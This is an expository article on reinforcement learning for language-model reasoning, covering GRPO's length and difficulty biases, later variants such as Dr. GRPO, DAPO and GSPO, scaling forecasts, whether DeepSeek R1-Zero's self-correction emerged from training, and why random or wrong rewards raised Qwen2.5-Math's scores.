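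Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had mostly stopped improving. When they removed the two normalisations, length levelled off, wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter, and accuracy did not drop. The loss function may therefore have caused part of the growth in length that many had taken as a sign of reflection.

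Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") divides the summed token losses by a constant, such as the token budget. DAPO divides them by the total number of tokens in the group. This weights all tokens within a group equally, but still gives each token less weight on problems where the group's responses are longer overall.

The bias is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO all divide by response length, although the PPO objective, as they write it, does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

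It is hard to tell whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* includes the division, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* does not. It has no sum over tokens and compares the probabilities of whole responses. The PPO programs show how far code can depart from a published formula, so we can't determine from either paper's formula what DeepSeek's code did.

### The difficulty bias

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a problem. If the advantage is just the reward minus the mean, the average push from that problem is proportional to $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises its success rate. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it changes the push, for large groups, to

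$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

The divisor is 0.5 for a problem that the model solves half the time, and 0.24 for one that it solves either one time in 16 or 15 times in 16. The same small improvement in success rate therefore counts twice as much on the very hard or very easy problem as on the one solved half the time. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) credits Davis and Recht with proving that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the expected reward instead of the expected reward itself.

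This is a bias only if the goal is to maximise average accuracy. A developer who cares most about hard problems might welcome the extra weight on rare successes, though perhaps not the extra weight on rare failures. In practice the choice seems to matter mainly when the problems are easy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that the rewards on easy training problems soon became almost identical. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then inflated the updates and made training unstable. Removing this division helped on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones.

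Another variant, RLOO, compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the other rollouts, whereas GRPO includes the rollout's own reward in the mean. Before any division by the standard deviation, this change only multiplies every advantage by $G/(G-1)$, or 16/15 for a group of 16, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, tells readers to expect a modest difference.

### Removing the penalty for drift

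Many developers also dropped the KL penalty, which holds the model close to a reference model. RLHF uses the penalty because a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a verifier does not have this weakness, because a correct answer is correct however strangely the model arrives at it. Yu and colleagues add that a model has to move a long way from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

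The DAPO table has no separate line for this change, so it doesn't show how removing the penalty affected scores. Recipes continued to differ on whether to use it for a while. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) lists the open recipes DeepScaleR, Open-RS3 and STILL-3 as keeping the penalty, and Skywork-OR1, AceReason and Polaris as training without it. There is good evidence that training can work without the penalty, but much less that removing it raises scores.

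### GSPO: clipping whole responses

The Qwen team at Alibaba ran into a more serious problem when GRPO runs on its very large models collapsed. Going back to an earlier copy of the model and changing the settings did not rescue them. The trouble was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 30 billion parameters, one update changed about 10% of the experts that the same response activated. A token's probability could therefore jump even though the parameters had barely changed, and GRPO's ratio for that token jumped with it. The team had been working around this by recording which experts the old model used and forcing the new one to use them again, which took extra memory and communication.

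Their new algorithm, GSPO, computes a single ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, small changes would compound. If all 1,000 tokens of a response became 1% more likely, the ratio would be about 21,000 instead of 1.01. GSPO then clips $s_i$ to a narrow range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the team's experiments. In a 1,000-token response, one token whose probability rises by 50% is enough to reach the upper limit if the rest stay the same. When a response passes the limit, all its tokens drop out of the update.

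GSPO discarded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster with the same compute, without the workaround that GRPO needed for mixture-of-experts models. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in GRPO, which rewards the whole response but corrects each token with a separate ratio. Each ratio is based on a single sample and so adds noise.

Other researchers have questioned that explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same size with GSPO's clipping but without using the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those from training with the weight. If the clipping limits are as narrow as Alibaba's, the weight is nearly always close to 1, which would explain the overlap. The benefit seems to come from discarding responses whose ratio is too far from 1. GSPO still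 divides by length in its gradient, so it does not remove the length bias.

### Do the improvements add up?

By mid-2025 the published advice conflicted. GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differed in whether and how they divided by length and by the standard deviation, and another algorithm, REINFORCE++, normalised rewards over the whole batch instead of each group. *Tricks or Traps* tested such choices in one codebase, using base and already fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

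Most of the techniques helped only in some settings. Raising the upper clipping limit helped the fine-tuned models but did little for the base models or made them worse, although DAPO had gained from it on an older base model. Weighting tokens equally helped base models, while fine-tuned ones usually did better when responses were weighted equally. Ignoring overlong rollouts helped with a budget of about 8,000 tokens but hardly at all with 20,000. A recipe with two techniques, equal token weights and a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, beat both GRPO and DAPO. The experiments covered only mathematics and one family of models, so Liu, Liu and colleagues have not shown that their two techniques are the right ones for other models or subjects. They do show that a gain in one setup does not reliably predict a gain in another.

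He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, went further in taking things away. They used plain GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and no drift penalty, and kept every setting fixed from start to finish. They started from two models with 1.5 billion parameters that already wrote long chains of thought, at least one of them distilled from R1. Scores are averages over nine mathematics benchmarks:

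| Starting model | Before | After JustRL | More elaborate rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 | 64.3 | 63.8 (QuestA) |

ProRL-V2 had nine training stages, and QuestA gave the model partial solutions as hints. JustRL estimates that it used about half as much compute as either. The differences in score are small, so the safest reading is that a long, simple run could achieve the same gains without the added stages or hints.

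When He and colleagues added DAPO's gradual length penalty to JustRL, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. The same penalty had raised DAPO's accuracy from 38% to 41%. This may be because the models started from different points. DAPO's model was learning to write at length, whereas JustRL's already wrote about 8,000 tokens per response and cut this to between 4,000 and 5,000 without any penalty. Adding a more lenient verifier, which rejects fewer correct answers over their formatting, lowered accuracy further, to 45%. This is surprising, since a more accurate reward should help. The researchers offer two guesses as to why, but say they don't know which parts of their recipe make it work.

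### Predicting large runs from small ones

Most of these comparisons share a weakness: they stop early. A change may speed up learning without affecting where it ends up, and a short experiment can't tell the two apart. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly at Meta, on separating them. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

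$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_\infty-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the success rate on held-out problems after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the rate at the start, and $R_\infty$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, for 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the first 1,500 as too erratic, and got a ceiling of 0.645 with $B=1.70$. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the forecast covered only the flattest part of the curve. With the fitted $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,909 hours, the model had made 93% of the possible gain up to the ceiling by the halfway point and 98% by the end. The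 forecast could still have been wrong, since a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same points.

Khatri's team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid each choice in turn, with 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Nearly all the versions reached the same ceiling to within 0.02, the margin of error that the team had estimated from three identical runs, and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Larger batches, more room to think and a larger model made more difference:

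| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 768 rollouts per batch, 14,000-token budget | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with 2,048 rollouts per batch | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Same as the first, with a 32,000-token budget | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The large batch and the long budget perform worse than the standard settings early in training but better by the end. A developer who stopped the comparison at 2,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the standard settings.

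Some choices, including the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss and numerical precision, did change the ceiling when the team tested them on a less refined recipe. Precision matters because the programs that generate rollouts and those that update the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratios. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but the same fix hardly mattered in the finished 8-billion-parameter recipe. Some apparent improvements in algorithms may therefore come from better tolerance of rounding errors.

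Khatri and colleagues also tested GSPO, which reached a higher ceiling than DAPO's loss, but several runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier copy worked for the small model but failed for Scout, the kind of model Alibaba had designed GSPO for. They looked for a bug and found none. They preferred CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax. CISPO caps the weight of a token whose ratio is too high but keeps its gradient, which PPO's clipping can remove.

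A later test suggests caution about the fitted ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fit the data almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, even though the straight line has no ceiling. Most runs end before the curve flattens, so a good fit to those runs is weak evidence of where the limit lies. Forecasts held up well to about twice the compute in mathematics but less well in coding and planning.

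### What developers still use in 2026

DAPO's higher upper clipping limit has lasted better than its other changes. Khatri's team and the JustRL team both treated it as part of the baseline. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to understanding short video dramas, keeps it and equal token weights but leaves out dynamic sampling. Instead of dynamic sampling, ScaleRL drops groups with uniform rewards without replacing them, which takes less compute. Khatri's team found that this raised the performance ceiling, while swapping in a length penalty brought no improvement. GSPO also remains in use despite the collapses at Meta. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of training a model on a sequence of agent tasks, citing its stability.

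More sophisticated ways of choosing training problems have helped less. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared plain random sampling with eight methods of selecting or reweighting problems, using the same GRPO recipe throughout. GRPO with random sampling raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B by 7.8 points, and none of the eight methods reliably beat it. Their averages were within one point of each other. Noise may have obscured small gains, and longer runs might reveal them, but the basic algorithm produced nearly all of the improvement.

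*What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, advises readers to begin with plain GRPO and add each fix only when the problem it addresses appears. If responses gradually get longer, they should change the normalisation as in Dr. GRPO. If too many groups have uniform rewards and the task can't be made easier, they should try dynamic sampling. If entropy falls early, they should try raising the clipping limit. By then researchers could recognise many ways a run can fail, but they were much less able to predict which fix a new model would need.

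## Did reinforcement learning create self-correction?

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and the required format, but during training the model increasingly went back over its work, checked results and tried other approaches. DeepSeek concluded that the model had developed these behaviors by itself. Within two months, other researchers found the same behaviors in the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create self-correction, though it made self-correction more common and may have made it more effective.

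### The "aha moment"

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* states that reflection and the exploration of alternatives "arise spontaneously". The team had left advice about how to reason out of the prompt to observe how the model developed.

The team's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions, for $a>1$, of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

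The model squares both sides twice and gets $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. After some text that DeepSeek omits, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for the researchers as well.

Checking is useful on this problem because squaring can add false solutions. The model's new equation is correct, and its left side factors into $(x^2+x+1-a)(x^2-x-a)$, which has four real roots that add up to zero. Only one of them, $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$, solves the original equation, so a solver who didn't check the roots would answer 0. The excerpt doesn't show whether the model avoided this mistake. The second attempt begins by squaring both sides, just like the first, and the excerpt ends as the model is about to square again, so it is evidence that the model restarted but not that it corrected a mistake.

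### Counting reflective words

DeepSeek later added data from the whole training run. Three experts listed ten words that suggest reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version that *Nature* published in September, describes the aha moment as this sudden increase in "wait".

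The spike in "wait" came at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek's engineers doubled the token limit and response length and accuracy also jumped. The higher limit may have encouraged the model to write "wait" more often. A response that reaches the limit before the final answer gets no accuracy reward, so starting again late in a long response is risky, and a higher limit reduces that risk. This is only an inference, because DeepSeek did not test the link. If "wait" was already rising sharply before step 8,200, the new limit can't have started the rise. A second run from step 8,200 with the old limit would help to show whether the change had an effect.

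The 5- to 7-fold rise in reflective words is also hard to interpret, since longer responses contain more words of every kind. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who identified GRPO's length bias, compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long, whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek does not say whether it adjusted its word counts for length. If it did not, longer responses could account for the whole rise, without reflective words making up a larger share of the text.

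Some of the words are also poor signs of reflection. "But" and "however" occur in all kinds of writing, and Liu, Chen and colleagues left "wait" off their own list because it produced too many false positives. They kept more specific terms such as "recheck" and "double-check", but even these can mislead. One response used "check again" only to describe trying the next value of $k$. They therefore also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the responses, and used each method to catch the other's errors.

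### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Earlier studies had found reflective words in the output of the smaller base models that people used to imitate R1-Zero, but DeepSeek's own base model might have been different. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran V3-Base with DeepSeek's prompt and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In one response, about the number of entries in the first rows of Pascal's triangle, the model breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula. So the base model could already, at least occasionally, abandon one approach and do better on the next attempt.

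The researchers sampled eight responses to each question and counted the question if at least one response contained self-reflection, so a model that rarely reflects can still score well. They also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, which agrees with DeepSeek's observation that self-reflection increased during training.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare behaviour, but not one that never occurs. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so even if only one in a thousand had contained a useful second attempt, the algorithm would have had about 5,300 examples to reinforce.

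V3-Base presumably learned to reflect from its pretraining text. The base models that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested favoured different phrases. Qwen models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", and Llama models preferred "think again". The two Qwen phrases never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. The researchers suggest that differences in pretraining data explain this.

Some of the relevant text may have come from other AI systems. In the revised version of its paper, DeepSeek disclosed that it had pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add such text on purpose, but the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Press reports in January 2025 had suggested that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. According to Scientific American's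 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure of this, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe could work without such copying.

V3-Base's training data ends two months before OpenAI announced o1, so those web pages could have contained worked answers from earlier OpenAI models, but not public examples of o1's reasoning. The disclosure therefore weakens the claim that R1-Zero developed its reasoning independently of other models, but it doesn't show that R1-Zero imitated o1.

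### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

If reinforcement learning needs some self-correction to start from, models that show little of it should gain less. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30-25+3)\times4$.

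Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. It finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%. The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' responses:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: giving up an approach that isn't working.
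- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining: working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. As its accuracy rose, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama hardly did either at any point in training. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of the behaviours overall but still backtracked little.

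Two models can differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the behaviours caused the gap. The researchers therefore changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, then briefly fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning, a step they called priming. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text that was rich or poor in the four behaviours.

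| Model and preparation | Countdown accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no preparation | About 60% |
| Llama, no preparation | About 30% |
| Llama, primed with all four behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Llama, primed with the same behaviours but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Llama, primed with empty or meaningless chains of thought | About 30–35% |
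| Llama, more pretraining on text rich in the behaviours | Similar to Qwen |
| Llama, more pretraining on text poor in them | Limited improvement |

The result with wrong answers is the most informative because none of those examples reached the target, so Llama can't have gained by memorising correct solutions. It learned a way of searching, and the verifier then rewarded the searches that succeeded. The chains of placeholder tokens, which were as long as the real examples, rule out the possibility that Llama just needed practice at writing more. Examples with an empty chain of thought even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before.

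Reinforcement learning strengthened only some of the behaviours Llama had been primed with. After priming with all four, the model backtracked and verified more as training went on, but set fewer subgoals and did less backward chaining. When the priming examples combined backtracking with just one of those last two behaviours, the model kept using that one. Training seems to have preserved the behaviours that helped in Countdown and reduced those the model didn't need.

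The pretraining experiment matters because priming used solutions to the same game the researchers then tested the model on. They used a larger Qwen model to sort web documents into two sets by behaviour and rewrite both in the same format. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. The different outcomes therefore can't be due to the format or the amount of text, although the documents may have differed in other ways, such as subject. The researchers also checked 200,000 documents from two large collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon in both.

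Gandhi and colleagues conclude that these behaviours help cause improvement under reinforcement learning, and the evidence for Countdown is strong. But Countdown is an especially favourable case, because a player who can't see the answer has to try combinations and discard the ones that fail. The researchers expect other tasks to favour other behaviours. Llama was also trained for only 250 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, so it might have begun to backtrack with more training.

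Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. When Liu, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama model on mathematics problems, its average score on five benchmarks rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After extra pretraining on FineMath, one of the two collections in which Gandhi's team found little backtracking, reinforcement learning raised the model's average from 6.0% to 14.8%. Better knowledge of mathematics probably explains more of that improvement than better habits of self-correction, though Liu, Chen and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

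### Does reflection make answers more accurate?

The Countdown experiments show that a tendency to self-correct can help a model learn, but not that a particular "wait" in a trained model's response makes the answer more likely to be right. Liu, Chen and colleagues took MATH questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

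This is weaker evidence against reflection than it may appear. R1-Zero solves about 96% of a standard set of MATH problems, so on many questions both groups of responses may have been almost entirely correct, leaving little room for a difference. The model may also reflect more when a response is going wrong. If reflection corrects some of those responses, the reflective group could end up no more accurate than the other even though reflection helped. Liu, Chen and colleagues also note that reflection may have helped the model explore during training, whatever its effect afterwards.

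DeepSeek, however, reports a comparison that suggests self-correction helps. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers, which used about 11,400 tokens in total, barely improved its score. DeepSeek argues that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model can find and fix its mistakes within a single long chain of thought. That is plausible, but R1 and GPT-4o also differ in base model and training, so self-correction may explain only part of the gap.

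The training method gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning created self-correction. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the reward credits the dead ends in a correct response along with the useful steps, so training could make reflective phrases more common even if they don't help. He also doubts that the written reasoning shows how the model reaches its answer, even when writing it out does clearly help.

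A model can also correct itself without saying so. Gandhi and colleagues report that late in its Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A word count would show less reflection here, although the model was still rejecting wrong answers.

A direct test would block reflective words such as "wait" as a model writes, or insert them where it would not have used them, and compare accuracy on the same problems. This would still test the words more than the behaviour, since a model that can't write "wait" may, like Qwen, keep checking without it. Experiments that replace individual tokens are a related approach.

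### What "emerged" can mean

Peer review made DeepSeek's account slightly more cautious. Scientific American reports that the team described the model in less human terms in response to the referees. In the January version, the team hoped that reinforcement learning would "unlock new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues write of "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" and say that reflection and verification "seemed to emerge organically". But they kept the aha moment, the "self-evolution" of the model and "the power and beauty of RL".

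Reinforcement learning did not create R1-Zero's self-correction, since responses from V3-Base show that model already restarting and rechecking its work before the run began. DeepSeek is right that it did not design the behaviour, and "emerged" is a fair word if it means only that.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning amplified self-correction than that it created the behavior. DeepSeek and Liu, Chen and colleagues both found more self-correction after training, although we can't tell from the word counts how much of the increase was due to responses getting longer. In Gandhi's experiments, reinforcement learning also strengthened backtracking in models that already showed it.

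Reinforcement learning may also have made self-correction more useful, by teaching the model when to recheck a step and how to fix it. That would matter more than writing "wait" more often. Researchers could measure this by giving V3-Base and R1-Zero the same partial solutions containing a mistake and comparing how often each model finds and fixes it. Neither DeepSeek nor Liu, Chen and colleagues did this, so their results don't show how much better R1-Zero became at correcting itself.

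## Why can random or wrong rewards raise scores?

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens habits that a model already has, the reward may not need to carry much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards that were unrelated to correctness or even given for wrong answers, and its mathematics scores rose nearly as much as with correct rewards. Other teams reproduced the effect but disagree about its cause.

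### Five rewards for the same model

Shao's team ran GRPO for 300 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had given extra pretraining on mathematics. The runs differed only in the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems.

| A response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
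| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. The researchers have two guesses about why this helped. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, so much of the reasoning behind them may have been sound. A response also had to state a readable final answer to earn the reward, so the reward may partly have taught the model to format its answers properly.

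The random reward eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points even when each response had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning it. At that rate, about one of the 1,024 rollouts in each step got a reward, and 98% of groups contributed nothing. When the chance was zero, the model did not change, as expected from the algorithm.

Correct rewards had a clearer lead on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, while correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

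The effect also depended on the model. Scores for OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI stayed roughly flat with the random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models gained little from the first three rewards or got worse.

### Training on a single problem

*Spurious Rewards* built on a surprising finding from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), that RLVR can produce large gains from one problem repeated throughout training. When Shao's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, its MATH-500 score rose by 26.0 points, only about 3 points less than with the full training set.

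When a model trains on a single problem, its rollouts still differ, so the algorithm can compare right answers with wrong ones. This can strengthen general behaviour, such as choosing a method that suits the model or finishing with a clear answer, but one problem can't teach the model much mathematics.

Training on one problem also worked much less well on Llama and OLMo. However, Shao and colleagues used the same problem for every model, although the original researchers had suggested that different models might need different problems. Shao and colleagues also left out a term that encourages varied responses. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, scored 71.2% on MATH-500 after the original team's training but 54.8% after theirs, so the setup matters a great deal.

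*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects improved them more.

### Clipping and the habit of reasoning in code

In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code that it cannot run, and then writes the program's output itself. For example, to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the distance is $3\sqrt{13}$.

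Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, the greater use of code alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59%, an increase equal to roughly half of the observed gain.

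Shao's team also forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score to 64.4% without training. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward no longer helped when the team gave it only to responses without Python. But the wrong-answer reward still raised the score on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so the use of code can't be the whole explanation.

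It is still unclear why random rewards would favour code. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the correctness of the rewarded responses doesn't explain the effect. The advantage averages zero for every kind of response, and without clipping the gradient also averages zero.

Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clip, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability within one batch. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Inside the clipping range, the upward pushes from lucky rollouts and the downward pushes from unlucky ones cancel on average. Above the range, the clip removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below the range, it does the opposite. The average gradient for a token is therefore proportional to $g(\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\rho$, where

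$$g(\rho)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -1 & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Clipping pulls tokens back toward their old probabilities. But as the DAPO paper had noted, a very common token can never reach the upper limit, while a rare one soon does. The clip therefore pulls down only the rare token, so common choices can grow more common while rare ones are held back. In Qwen2.5-Math, the common choice is to write code, which happens to work well. In other models, the same bias would strengthen habits that don't help.

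To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. This result is weaker than it sounds, because two of the methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. With the third, which turned off clipping in the code, results varied widely between runs and some reached high scores. In June 2025 the researchers left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

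By then Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had disputed it in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the random-reward training with similar settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. That calculation is weak evidence, because the unclipped part averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small but consistent correction could add up over hundreds of updates. The training runs are better evidence, and they suggest that random rewards can raise scores without clipping.

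### Memorised test problems

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the problem word for word | Llama3.1-8B does so |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
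| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. This is strong evidence that its pretraining data contained much of the test, a problem known as contamination.

To test whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards, Wu's team generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards raised performance steadily, past the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random and wrong-answer rewards gave no reliable improvement, and penalising correct answers made performance collapse.

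This supports the contamination account, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Their answers are often long decimals, and the team had to replace the usual 0/1 reward with one that measures closeness to the right answer. A model could fail to benefit from random rewards here because the task is different, even if memory contributed little to its earlier gains. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which memorised answers can't explain. The model may have memorised ways of solving these problems as well as some of the answers.

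Contamination alone doesn't explain why a model would need training to give answers it had already memorized. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. As they trained the model with rewards for wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama became worse at both. The team argues that training opened a shortcut from the prompt to a stored answer, and traced the shortcut's trigger to layers 18 to 20.

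They then restored part of these layers to their state before the training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to answer, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. However, the team counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show. The untrained model scored 78% when retested on this MATH-500 set, so many of the questions may have entered the set by chance.

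A more selective test weakened the suspected shortcut only when a detector found signs of memorization. This removed 19 of the 128 new successes on MATH-500 and changed nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The result suggests that retrieval contributed to the gains, but the other 109 successes remained.

### Starting scores that were too low

The size of a gain also depends on the score before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and a poor prompt makes it look weaker than it is. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt, filler text of the kind designers use to test page layouts, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt. Without any training, this prompt raised the score nearly as much as the random rewards did.

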